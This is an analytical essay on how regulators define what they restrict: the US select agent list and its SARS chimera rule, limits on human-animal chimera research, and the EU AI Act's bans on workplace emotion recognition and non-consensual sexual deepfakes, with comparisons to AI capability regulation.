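The National Research Council committee thought a list of names was a reasonable model, mainly because it suits a "chain of custody", which tracks cultures by name and doesn't require anyone to measure how dangerous they are. A registered sender ships a named culture to a registered recipient, and each laboratory records who opened the freezer. If a culture turns up where it shouldn't be, investigators can trace it back through the records.

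The US government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also identified the models by name. This made clear which models it covered, but the order did not apply to other models that, according to Anthropic, could write the same attack code.

The select agent list has this drawback too, because a new pathogen is outside the regulations until scientists have named it, studied it and persuaded officials to add it. The committee called the regulations "appropriately backwards-looking" for that reason. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, had killed at least 723,205 people in the United States by October 2021, according to CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021), and it was still not a select agent. A pathogen's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that it is safe. Leaving SARS-CoV-2 off was presumably sensible, since guarding laboratory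 stocks achieves little when the virus is already widespread.

A list of names can also cover harmless microbes. The committee pointed out that a microbial species commonly has both dangerous and harmless members, with no clear boundary between them. It described "select agent" as a policy designation with no fixed biological meaning. Officials may weigh public perception, economic damage and intelligence reports, none of which anyone could determine from a genome.

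### Could a genetic sequence replace the name?

In 2006, the federal biosecurity board had asked whether regulators could stop listing pathogens by name and instead predict an organism's dangerous features directly from its genetic sequence. Companies were getting better at making DNA to order, so people might soon build a pathogen without obtaining a sample, and chain-of-custody rules would do little to stop them. Genetic modification was also blurring the boundaries between named species. The National Research Council set up a committee to work out what scientific advances such predictions would require.

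The committee's answer in 2010 was that such a system was not possible and would not be "in the usefully near future". It ranked predictions by difficulty:

1. what a single protein does;
2. what a group of proteins does when they act together;
3. how a whole organism behaves alone in a controlled environment;
4. how two or more organisms interact in nature.

The abilities to cause disease and to spread between people belong at the bottom of this list, with the hardest problems, because they depend on the host and the surroundings as well as the microbe, and a sequence describes only the microbe. The National Research Council concluded that experience with an agent was the only reliable guide to its danger, and that prediction good enough for regulators might be decades or more than a century away.

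The law makes the problem harder. A scientist can use a forecast that is right most of the time, but the committee noted that a statute like this one needs a definite answer. That seems right when a violation can bring ten years in prison. The 2026 policy may have been able to use a phrase as loose as "substantial risk" because its penalty is the loss of grants. Courts would probably be less willing to accept the phrase in a criminal case.

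The committee thought it was feasible to classify a new sequence based only on whether it is similar enough to a known agent to share its name. A regulator would have to decide how many of the agent's genetic parts must be present and how similar each must be to the original. A DNA company could then check an order against the rule and get a clear answer, although it would not learn whether the finished organism would work. The committee also outlined a "yellow flag" system for worrying sequences that did not qualify as select agents. Experts would review the evidence on each sequence in a shared database and mark the ones of concern, but the system would have no legal force.

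The committee offered both ideas for consideration but recommended neither, because it had not studied their costs. It did recommend that the government define what each listed name covers clearly enough for anyone to determine from an organism's genome whether it is on the list.

It also opposed any research programme meant solely to improve prediction for the regulations, because a tool that can identify dangerous sequences can also help someone design them. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its 2026 models, which outperformed specialised models at a prediction task of this kind.

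That result suggests that the easier kinds of prediction have improved a lot since 2010. AI is improving so fast that "more than a century" seems too long an estimate for the harder kinds as well. Regulation does not yet reflect any such progress. CDC said in 2023 that it could not predict how infectious or virulent the SARS hybrids would be, and the 2026 funding policy relies on expert judgement.

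### A trait inside the list: the SARS hybrids

The hybrids exposed a gap between two names. SARS-CoV, the virus behind the original SARS disease, was on the list, and SARS-CoV-2 was not. The regulations covered genetic material from a listed virus only if it could produce an infectious virus, which takes most of the genome. A laboratory could therefore move a single gene from the listed virus into the unlisted one without asking anybody. CDC feared a hybrid, or "chimeric virus", that spread like SARS-CoV-2 and killed like SARS-CoV. (Human-animal chimeras are a different subject.)

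CDC closed the gap on 17 November 2021 with an interim rule that took effect the same day. Agencies normally ask for public comment first, but CDC argued that it had good cause to skip this because nobody was overseeing the experiments. The new entry covers hybrids that result from "any deliberate manipulation" that adds to SARS-CoV-2 "nucleic acids coding for SARS-CoV virulence factors". Making such a hybrid became a restricted experiment, as did putting SARS-CoV-2 virulence factors into SARS-CoV.

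The entry is defined partly by name and partly by trait. Both viruses are familiar, and a laboratory usually knows whether it altered something deliberately, but "virulence factors" is harder to interpret. Two of the three people who commented on the interim rule asked CDC to define its terms better, and the agency agreed. The Federal Register (2023) notice of the final rule, dated 3 March, defines virulence factors as "genes or gene modifications that are associated with virulence". These determine, among other things, a pathogen's ability to replicate and to spread within its host. Since a virus does little besides replicate and spread, the definition could cover most of its genes. CDC put the definition in the notice and in guidance but left the text of the regulation unchanged.

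The guidance makes the rule broader and easier to apply. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says that a change to a virulence factor could bring SARS-CoV-2 under the regulations if it makes the virus genetically more similar to SARS-CoV, "even if it is only one nucleic acid that is modified", which presumably means one letter of the genetic code. The program's *SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses Guidance Overview* (2023) describes an experiment that is not restricted, in which researchers alter a virulence factor but the changes don't match anything at the same positions in SARS-CoV. The lack of a match is the only reason given.

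Whether the rule applies therefore depends on resemblance, much as the 2010 committee had suggested. The rule arose from concern about how dangerous a virus might become, but a laboratory applies it by comparing its planned sequence with published ones, and the results don't always match how dangerous the virus is.

| Virus | Is it a select agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SARS-CoV-2 from a patient, however severe the illness | No | SARS-CoV-2 is not on the list |
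| SARS-CoV-2 with one deliberate change to a virulence factor that matches SARS-CoV | Possibly | One matching change can be enough |
| SARS-CoV-2 with a deliberate change to a virulence factor that matches nothing in SARS-CoV | No | It has gained nothing from SARS-CoV |
| A hybrid that turns out to be weaker | Yes, unless the programme excludes it | Officials must approve an exclusion |
| An excluded hybrid that someone has made virulent again | Yes | Restoring virulence cancels the exclusion |

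The third row shows a real gap in this rule, though the separate funding policy might cover the experiment. The second row shows a drawback of using a test that people can apply before doing the work. One of the programme's examples treats an experiment as restricted even though nobody yet knows what many of the transferred genes do.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of SARS‑CoV/SARS‑CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses* still requires some judgement. Its list of virulence factors is explicitly incomplete, and each laboratory is responsible for submitting work that qualifies. If a covered change arises by accident, the laboratory should ask for advice. An application must also describe the hybrid's "predicted biological characteristics", although the agency says that it cannot predict them itself.

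The rule's effect is hard to judge. By September 2022, CDC had received no requests to work with the hybrids, from either registered or new laboratories. In 2024 the programme received only two requests for restricted experiments of any kind, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved them. Cost is unlikely to have deterred laboratories that were already registered, since the Federal Register estimates that adding the hybrids to a registration costs about $67. A medium-sized laboratory starting from nothing would pay about $79,000 in its first year. The rule may have deterred people, or there may have been little interest in the work. One of the 2021 commenters worried that such rules would gradually slow science and leave the country less prepared, but these figures are not enough to tell whether that has happened.

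### Proving that a strain is harmless

A laboratory that has weakened a select agent can ask the Federal Select Agent Program to exclude the strain from the regulations. The programme asks for a record of the strain causing no disease in people or relevant animals, a description of the genetic changes that weakened it, and measurements from properly controlled animal tests. It also asks for data showing that the strain rarely reverts to its dangerous form, and an assessment of how hard it would be to restore its virulence deliberately. If officials agree, they publish the exclusion so that other laboratories can use the strain.

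The burden of proof therefore falls on the applicant. The organism is presumed dangerous because of its name, and it stays on the list if the evidence is uncertain. Officials can wait for experimental results instead of forecasting, which avoids the problem that made prediction fail. In 2024, the programme denied the only new exclusion request it received, which was for a weakened strain of African swine fever virus.

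An exclusion ends if anyone manipulates the strain in a way that "restores or enhances its virulence". Here the regulations depend on a trait, which is easier to judge than most because the altered strain can be compared with the original. But breaches are hard to find. A laboratory that holds only excluded strains doesn't need to register, so inspectors have no routine reason to visit it.

The exclusion criteria would transfer quite well to open-weight AI models. Regulators could require a developer who claimed to have removed a dangerous skill to show that it was gone and how much effort it would take to restore. The retraining experiments in *Deep Ignorance* measured something close to that effort. A withdrawal clause would be much less useful, since anyone can retrain a downloaded model at home.

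### Five years to remove three bacteria

The December 2024 revision removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. Following the statute's criteria, CDC explained that the disease kills few people, rarely passes between them and responds to antibiotics. Commenters added that listing the bacteria had held back better tests and vaccines and had discouraged scientists from entering the field. In 2024 the three species were the agents that laboratories most often registered with CDC.

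CDC first asked for comments on removing the species in March 2020. Of the 335 comments, 325 supported removing at least one of the species, and two favoured keeping them. An advisory committee discussed the responses at seven meetings that year. CDC proposed the change in January 2024, and it took effect on 16 January 2025, nearly five years after the first request for comments. If an uncontroversial removal takes that long, the list probably includes some entries that are no longer justified.

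In the same revision, officials chose a simple rule over an accurate one. CDC accepted that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin don't meet the standard for Tier 1, the group of agents under the tightest security. It kept them there because the toxin itself belongs in Tier 1 and laboratories would have struggled to apply different rules to the bacteria and the toxin. The regulations also exclude the milder of the two main variants of monkeypox, but common diagnostic tests can't tell the two apart, so a sample of unknown type counts as a select agent.

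CDC moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 even though nine of the ten people who commented on the virus opposed the move. The agency cited a fatality rate of 40% to 100% and the virus's spread between people.

One commenter argued that a list is no longer suitable when pathogens may be engineered or unknown, and that the programme should regulate by risk instead. CDC replied that the 2002 act requires it to keep a list, though it might consider adding more tiers at the next review. That review is due in December 2026 under the statute's two-year timetable.

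## Limits on human-animal chimeras

Regulators of human-animal chimeras want to keep scientists from creating animals with human-like minds, but nobody knows how to measure whether an animal has one. They instead restrict things they can observe, such as the species of the animal and its age when it receives the human cells. They can't check these proxies the way regulators of pathogens can. The select agent list uses a pathogen's name as a proxy for its danger, but epidemiologists can at least count the people a pathogen kills and correct the list.

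A human-animal chimera is an organism with living cells from both a human and another animal. It differs from a hybrid such as a mule, in which every cell combines the genes of both parents. Most of the controversy concerns human pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into almost any tissue. Scientists take them from human embryos or make them by reprogramming adult cells.

Stanford Medicine (2015) described some possible benefits. Researchers might use cells from a person with sickle-cell disease to produce an animal with the same disease, then test drugs on it. An animal engineered to lack a pancreas might grow one from human cells, and surgeons could perhaps transplant the organ into a patient.

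### Two traits, one of them measurable

Regulators mainly fear creating an animal that has human-like mental capacities or one that produces human sperm or eggs. Two animals of the second kind might mate and conceive a human embryo.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* sets out the main ethical arguments. According to one, giving human capacities to an individual "trapped" in an animal's body is an affront to human dignity. According to another, creatures that nobody can classify as human or non-human would cause moral confusion, since many social practices depend on the distinction. A third is that great apes may already be so close to being persons that most chimera research on them is wrong.

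A laboratory can find out whether an animal makes human sperm or eggs by examining its testes or ovaries, but there is no equivalent test for the mind. Scientists can count the human neurons in a brain, but they cannot infer from the count what the animal can think or feel, and they disagree about how animal sentience compares with human sentience. Even a good behavioural test would come too late, because somebody would first have to create and raise the animal, which is what regulators want to prevent.

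Some rules on chimeras refer directly to a mental trait. The scientific review *Running the full human developmental clock in interspecies chimeras* reports that many jurisdictions prohibit putting human stem cells into animals if this results in "higher brain function".

An inspector could not tell when a laboratory had broken such a rule. Rules that people can apply rely on proxies instead.

### The main rules and their proxies

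| Rule | Proxy | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 2009 | Host species, stage of development, breeding | Federal funding for putting human stem cells into early primate embryos, or for breeding animals that may carry human sperm or eggs |
| NIH moratorium, 2015 | Stage of development | Federal funding for putting human pluripotent cells into any very early vertebrate embryo |
| NIH proposal, 2016 | Species, stage, breeding, effect on the brain | Would have replaced the moratorium with committee review and widened the 2009 bans |
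| UK law, 2008 | Balance of human and animal material, time | Embryos that are at least half human |
| Japanese rules before 2019 | Purpose, time, transfer to a uterus | Any chimeric embryo meant to develop past 14 days |
| International Society for Stem Cell Research guidelines, 2021 | Host species, transfer to a uterus, breeding | Pregnancies in humans and great apes, and mating of animals that may carry human sperm or eggs |

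The American rules grew out of advice to scientists. The National Academies (2007) recommended against putting human embryonic stem cells into the blastocysts of non-human primates "at this time". A blastocyst is a hollow ball of cells that forms a few days after fertilisation. NIH (2009) adopted a similar limit in guidelines that mostly concern the donation of human embryos, and extended it to reprogrammed adult cells. It also refused to fund the breeding of animals in which human stem cells might have contributed to sperm or eggs.

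The breeding rule is closer to a use ban than a trait ban. A scientist may have an animal that carries human eggs but may not use federal money to breed it. This sensibly addresses the fear of a human embryo in an animal's womb, and it hinders research little, because a researcher who wants a pancreas from a pig doesn't need to breed the pig.

On 23 September 2015 NIH went much further and stopped funding new research that puts human pluripotent cells into the embryo of any non-human vertebrate before gastrulation, when an embryo's cells form the layers that later become its organs. A human cell that joins an embryo this early could end up almost anywhere in the body, including the brain. NIH (2015) explained that some scientists were considering growing human organs in animal embryos, and that it wanted to study the science, the ethics and the animals' welfare first. According to the Progress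 Educational Trust, a British charity, NIH had not yet received any applications to make sheep or pig embryos of this kind.

In August 2016, NIH proposed a replacement that would have been stricter about primates and more lenient about other animals. *Next Steps on Research Using Animal Embryos Containing Human Cells* (2016) would have extended the primate ban to embryos younger than a blastocyst, and the breeding ban to any human cell that might contribute to sperm or eggs. Other work on early embryos could have gone ahead after a new steering committee considered it. The committee would also have considered experiments on older animals, except rodents, if human cells might substantially change the brain.

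NIH never put the proposal into effect. NIH's *4.1.14 Human Stem Cell Research*, the section of its grant rules that applies in 2026, still contains both 2009 bans unchanged, followed by the 2015 ban on early embryos. The 2015 moratorium was supposed to last while officials considered a policy, and it has now lasted more than eleven years. In January, NIH (2026) paused approvals of new embryonic stem cell lines, but it let researchers keep using the 503 lines already approved and did not change the limits on chimeras.

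British law regulates embryos according to how human they are. *Human–animal chimeras*, a review of the ethics of farming animals with human organs, explains that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, as amended in 2008, covers embryos that are entirely or predominantly human, or equally human and animal. Scientists need a licence to make one of these "human admixed embryos" and cannot keep it beyond 14 days. The act does not stop them grafting human embryonic cells into animals. The proportion of human material is a reasonable test for a human embryo but a poor proxy for a human-like mind. A pig with a small share of human cells would fall outside the act, and under the general law on animal experiments, even if all of those cells were in its brain.

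Japan used to have some of the tightest limits. *Ethical acceptability of research on human-animal chimeric embryos* describes guidelines from 2001 that allowed scientists to make such embryos only for basic research on transplantable organs. Scientists could culture the embryos for at most 14 days and could not transfer them to any uterus. Japan's parliament wanted to prevent individuals that blurred the boundary between human and animal. But nobody can grow a usable organ in 14 days, so the guidelines also prevented scientists from producing the organs that the research was meant to lead to.

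In March 2019 Japan loosened its restrictions on human-animal chimeras. Raposo (2021), in *The new Japanese regulation on human/non-human chimeras*, writes that scientists may now make chimeras with human brain cells, transfer them to a uterus and let them develop beyond 14 days, possibly to birth. But Ishii (2026), in *Beyond human dignity concerns*, finds that Japan, like the United States and China, still generally requires measures against chimeras that might acquire human-like dignity.

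The International Society for Stem Cell Research is a professional body with no legal power, but many institutions consult its guidelines. *Running the full human developmental clock in interspecies chimeras* describes its earlier approach as permitting some kinds of chimeric embryo, prohibiting others and requiring institutional review for all of them. The 2021 guidelines kept that structure. They prohibit transferring a chimeric embryo to the uterus of a human or a great ape, and breeding animals that may have human sperm or eggs. They allow a pregnancy in a pig if a specialised committee approves.

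### Three experiments

In April 2021 a team from China and the United States reported in the journal Cell that it had put human stem cells into macaque embryos six days after fertilisation. A day later it found human cells in 132 embryos. After ten days 103 were still developing, but by day 19 only three were alive. The team kept all of them in laboratory dishes.

This work went beyond the American limits on host species and stage of development, and the longest-lived embryos passed the 14-day limit that Japan had abandoned. None of the embryos had a brain in which human cells could be counted, so the experiment gave no direct evidence about human-like minds. It did give some support to the special rule for primates by showing that human cells could survive in the embryo of a fairly close relative.

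The pig experiment came closer to the medical goal. In September 2023, scientists in Guangzhou reported in Cell Stem Cell that they had added human cells to pig embryos that could not form normal kidneys. They transferred 1,820 embryos to 13 sows and examined five of the embryos after 25 or 28 days. Human cells made up 50% to 60% of the early kidneys. The team saw very few human cells in the brain and spinal cord, and none in the tissue that develops into testes or ovaries.

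These results are encouraging, but five embryos are a small sample, and none was more than about a quarter of the way through a pig's pregnancy. A few human cells might multiply later. There is also no agreed threshold for human cells in the brain, so a regulator could not tell from these results whether "very few" was acceptable.

By contrast, mice at Stanford University ended up with millions of human neurons. In September 2026, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues described mice that they had engineered to lack most of the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain involved in reasoning and memory. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) reports that the team transplanted organoids, small clumps of lab-grown human brain tissue, into the animals soon after birth. According to Cottier's *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds*, each mouse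 received four organoids of about 100,000 neurons, which grew within months to roughly four million neurons and sent fibres as far as the spinal column.

NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that the mice had lost about 14 million of their own neurons. Those with human tissue did better at memory tasks and at interacting with other mice than depleted mice without it. This looks more like mice recovering ordinary abilities than gaining human ones, and the human neurons did not form the layers of a normal cortex. But it is hard to be sure what the human neurons contributed, because their activity is difficult to separate from that of the mouse neurons, according to Alysson Muotri, a geneticist who did not take part in the research.

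None of NIH's three bans covers the experiment, because the human cells went into newborn mice, not embryos or primates, and the aim was not to breed animals with human sperm or eggs. The chimera rules did not bar federal money for a mouse with four million human neurons, but they did bar it for the pig embryos, which had hardly any human cells in their brains. Even the 2016 proposal would have allowed the mouse experiment, because it exempted rodents. Legislators who use computing power as a proxy for an AI model's abilities similarly risk restricting models that lack the abilities they are worried about and missing models that have them.

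The exemption may still be right. A mouse has a small brain and a short life, and it seems very unlikely that four million disorganised human neurons would give it anything like a human mind. Hongkui Zeng, a brain scientist at the Allen Institute, was more concerned about using the technique in larger, longer-lived animals (NPR).

The Stanford team set its own time limit, stopping the experiments when the human cells were about six months old, before they could form a connection that researchers in human development consider a hallmark of consciousness. The limit depends on the age of the cells because human neurons develop at their slow human pace even inside a mouse. Nita Farahany, a law professor on the project's external ethics board, agreed with the decision but told NPR that people might question the limit. An animal on its way to consciousness might already have interests that deserve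 protection. Ordinary mice are presumably conscious to some degree too, so the marker would not show that a mouse had gained a specifically human kind of awareness.

### Are the proxies too crude?

Within weeks, scientists objected to the 2015 moratorium in a letter to the journal Science, *Lift NIH restrictions on chimera research* (2015). They pointed out that many oversight mechanisms already existed for research with human cells. They thought that earlier studies did not support the fears about human neurons and reproductive cells, and that continued discussion between scientists and bioethicists would be enough to keep the work responsible. Some of them worked in the field they were defending, but their complaint about lost research is fair. Growing an organ from human cells generally requires adding them early, so the moratorium blocks the most promising medical use to prevent a brain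 that the researchers are not trying to make.

The bioethicist Insoo Hyun would put animal welfare ahead of worries about "moral humanization", according to BioEdge. This is practical because vets already have ways of assessing pain and distress, and a chimera's suffering is a problem whether or not its mind resembles ours. But an animal could have morally important new capacities without showing any more distress than other animals, and welfare inspectors might miss them.

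*Rethinking the oversight conditions of human–animal chimera research* (2021) makes the more damaging criticism that the animals guidelines single out for extra scrutiny do not match those that the reasons for scrutiny would pick out. The Stanford mice and the Guangzhou pigs illustrate this mismatch well, though both experiments came after the paper.

Caution can be justified even if the proxies are inaccurate. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops told NIH that it accepted respectful research on animals, but that human dignity set limits to it (BioEdge). People who do not share the bishops' theology can reach a similar conclusion from uncertainty, because a laboratory that created an animal with a human-like mind might not notice that it had done something terrible to that animal. A reviewer can also see from a proposal which species it uses and when the human cells go in, without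 having to guess at a "substantial risk" as under the 2026 pathogen policy.

This argument is strongest for great apes and weakest for early pig embryos that scientists will not allow to be born. A laboratory can stop those embryos' development at a fixed date and count the human cells in the brain before anyone decides whether to let the next group develop further. The Guangzhou experiment produced this sort of evidence. A rule that set limits in stages would still use a proxy, but the cell count is much closer to the trait than the date the cells were added. Ishii wants clearer guidance and stricter oversight on both dignity and animal welfare, and adds that the existing welfare principles will be harder to apply to animals with several human organs.

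### Other money and other countries

NIH's limits apply only to research that NIH funds. Bills in the Senate in 2005 and the House in 2016 would have outlawed several kinds of chimera, but neither passed, according to *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras*. A privately funded American laboratory can therefore do research that a federally funded one cannot. Scimex's *Mice implanted with lab-grown human brain tissue* (2026) lists university funds and private foundations as funders of the Stanford mouse project, and no NIH grant. This shows that work on this scale can proceed without NIH. It is not evidence that the moratorium led the project to seek private money, since the moratorium did not cover it.

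Restrictions have led at least one scientist to move abroad. Hiromitsu Nakauchi had grown rat pancreases in mice and wanted to try growing human pancreases in pigs. Japan opposed the research, so he moved his group to Stanford, where he had trouble getting federal funding, as *Human–animal chimeras* recounts. About three and a half years after the American moratorium began, Japan relaxed the rules that had led him to leave.

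Both the monkey and the pig embryos came from laboratories in China. It is hard to say how much of this work would have happened in the United States if NIH had funded it, because China has invested heavily in the field for its own reasons. The moratorium did not prevent the experiments, and it left American officials with less influence over how scientists carried them out.

Funding bans can be more effective where researchers have fewer alternatives. Canadian law prohibits adding animal cells to human embryos but not the reverse. The country's main research funders refuse to support either, and *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* concludes that this effectively blocks the work.

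## The European Union's banned AI practices

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it sets conditions for risky systems, but Article 5 bans practices that lawmakers considered unacceptable. Article 5 applies to anyone who supplies an AI system in the EU, wherever the supplier is based and whoever paid for the work. That makes it harder to avoid than the limits on chimera research, many of which a laboratory can avoid by finding private money or moving abroad.

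The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They include bans on scoring people on their social behaviour and on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The EU has since added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Most entries on the list ban conduct, but two come closer to banning a trait. One covers software that infers people's emotions, whose legality depends on where someone uses it. The other is the new ban on sexual images, under which the legality of a general image generator depends largely on its supplier's safeguards.

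### Three verbs and the people they bind

Article 5 forbids "placing on the market", "putting into service" and "use". A company places an AI system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU, even for free. It puts a system into service by supplying it for first use or by starting to use it itself. The first two terms mainly cover providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The third covers deployers, the organisations that use it. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that applying the article requires a case-by-case assessment.

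None of the three verbs is "develop" or "possess". A company may therefore build a system in its own laboratory that it could not sell in Europe, whereas an unregistered American laboratory breaks the select agent rules just by keeping a listed pathogen. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital-rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, says that a European company may also build a banned system and export it.

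The act's duties for users also do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. Criminal law, rather than the act, would therefore probably apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with an annual turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €140,000.

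National authorities do most of the enforcement, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the European Data Protection Supervisor also has a role. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of two groups of systems, with some exceptions. The first is systems, such as the leading chatbots, whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The second is AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and order it to give access to its AI systems. If the company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

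### Inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5 forbids AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. Lawmakers doubted the science behind these systems, because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. They also thought workers and students have too little power to refuse.

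The first ground makes this ban unusual, because the software may not have the ability its makers advertise. A regulator only has to show that a product is meant to detect anger, not that it can, and the supplier's brochure will often be enough evidence. This avoids most of the difficulty of testing for a capability.

The preamble lists the emotions covered, such as happiness, anger, shame and contempt, and excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. The ban therefore doesn't apply to a system that warns a sleepy lorry driver. It also doesn't apply to software that detects a smile, unless the software infers that the person is happy.

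The act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. The ban itself does not mention such data, but the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret it as having the same limit. The ban therefore covers software that judges an employee's mood from her face, voice or typing rhythm, but not software that judges it from the wording of her emails. This distinction is easy to apply, but it seems strange, since the emails may well reveal more.

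The European Commission published draft guidelines on prohibited AI practices on 4 February, two days after companies had to start complying, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* leaves authoritative interpretation of the Act to the EU's Court of Justice.

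In the guidelines' call centre example, a company breaks the ban if it uses voice analysis to track whether its employees are getting angry, but not if it uses the same software to track whether its customers are. Every call contains both voices, so a company that wants to monitor only its customers has to make sure the system ignores its staff.

The guidelines define the workplace broadly enough to include recruitment, so an employer can't use the software on job applicants either. They define the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception is for treatment and similar purposes, and the safety exception is for protecting life and health, not property. An employer therefore can't use the software to monitor staff for signs of burnout, even if the aim is to help them.

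Emotion recognition remains legal outside work and education. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains that since August 2026 organisations have had to tell people when they are exposed to it. The act also classes it as high-risk, but the stricter duties this brings will not apply until December 2027 because the 2026 regulation postponed them.

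EDRi objects that police and migration authorities can still use the technology. The objection is fair, because a migrant questioned at a border has even less power to refuse than an office worker, and the scientific basis is no stronger there. The choice of settings covered by the ban looks more like a political compromise than a consequence of the two stated grounds.

Still, a ban on the ability to infer emotions would have been much harder to justify. Any general chatbot that accepts photographs can guess whether someone in a picture looks sad, so legislators would have had to outlaw most leading models or make their developers suppress an ordinary skill. They avoided this by tying the ban to a setting.

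### How the deepfake ban became law

A "nudifier" is an app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, customers need only an email address to sign up, and their first few pictures are free.

The ban followed a scandal involving Grok, the general-purpose chatbot built into the social network X. Around New Year 2026, users got Grok to alter photographs so that women, and in some cases children, appeared undressed. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission, the Irish data protection regulator and two British regulators opened formal investigations into sexualised AI images.

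The Commission had already proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify and delay parts of it, but they did not include a deepfake ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that several political groups in the European Parliament and several national governments wanted to add one. The Council, which represents the governments, and the Parliament both included the ban in their negotiating positions of March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

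Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The votes are weak evidence of support for the ban itself, because members were voting on the whole package. EDRi urged members to reject the package for weakening other protections, although it called the harms from sexual deepfakes real and severe. It also argued that the act's own annual procedure for adding bans would have allowed proper consultation with the people affected.

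### Is an image model illegal because it can do this?

The new point (ba) of Article 5 applies to an AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. The system is banned unless that person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive, regardless of consent.

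On their own, these words could outlaw any image model that a determined user can push into producing such a picture. But the next paragraph of the article narrows them. A provider breaks the ban in only two cases:

1. The forbidden material is "the intended purpose of the AI system".
2. The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken enough care to stop it.

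To take enough care, a provider must have "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" the material. It must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

A general image model is therefore legal even if it can make these images, provided its safeguards are good enough. According to the preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities of AI systems". The article itself uses the word "capabilities" only in a list of features that can make the outcome foreseeable. In effect, the EU has banned dedicated nudifiers outright and applied a rule on outputs to all other systems, with reasonable care as a defence. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", which is accurate for apps but not for a chatbot like Grok.

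The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, and detecting abusive users. A provider can therefore either remove the ability or block its use.

| Product | Does its provider break the ban? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An app that promises to undress anyone | Yes | The forbidden images are its purpose |
| A general image service with good filters | No | It may have the ability, but it has adequate safeguards |
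| The same service after ignoring reports of misuse for weeks | Probably | Providers must also correct misuse |
| A tool for making nudes of oneself, with a reliable check on who is in the photograph | No | The person depicted has consented |
| A downloadable system that makes the images as soon as someone installs it | Probably | The outcome is foreseeable and needs no modification |
| A downloadable system that a stranger has retrained to make them | Probably not | The retraining may count as a significant modification |

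Removing a model's ability to make fake nudes works badly for images of adults because it also rules out consensual uses, such as the tool for making nudes of oneself. A model that can make a fake nude of someone who agreed to it can also make one of someone who didn't, and the two can look exactly alike, so a filter can't detect consent from the image. Child sexual abuse material has almost no lawful counterpart, so a developer who removes the ability to make it gives up much less.

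EDRi expects providers to filter too much, which it says could harm sex workers and limit access to content such as sexual health information and research. The preamble exempts medical images, art that doesn't realistically show an identifiable person in this way, and edits that leave existing nudity unchanged. But a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover may find it simpler to block all nudity than to work out which exemption applies.

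The definition is also limited to exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the preamble says that realistic partial nudity is otherwise allowed. Many of the Grok pictures put women in bikinis. Such a picture can fall outside the ban even if it humiliates its subject.

### How good must the safeguards be?

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden material. The preamble seems to set a lower standard, treating measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. Neither gives a numerical threshold. A filter that failed once in 10,000 hostile attempts would be very good, but it would still let through about 100 images if a popular service received a million such attempts.

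A regulator could at least compare products. If one large image service fulfils a request that all the others refuse, its provider will struggle to call its safeguards state of the art. This standard should also become stricter as safeguards improve, so a filter adequate in 2026 may not be adequate in 2028.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Users commonly adapt image models with small add-on files that other people have made, which takes minutes and no expertise. It is unclear whether this is a "significant technical modification". The change is small in technical terms, but it can restore an ability that the developer removed. If it doesn't count as significant, the developer would have to anticipate such add-ons.

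The duty to correct misuse is also weaker for these models, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Under the preamble, a provider need only make corrections that are reasonable given how it released the system.

Article 5 may also leave a larger gap. It applies to AI systems, and the act treats a model without an interface or other software around it as a component of a system. The developer of a downloadable model could argue that the ban applies only to whoever builds an app with the model.

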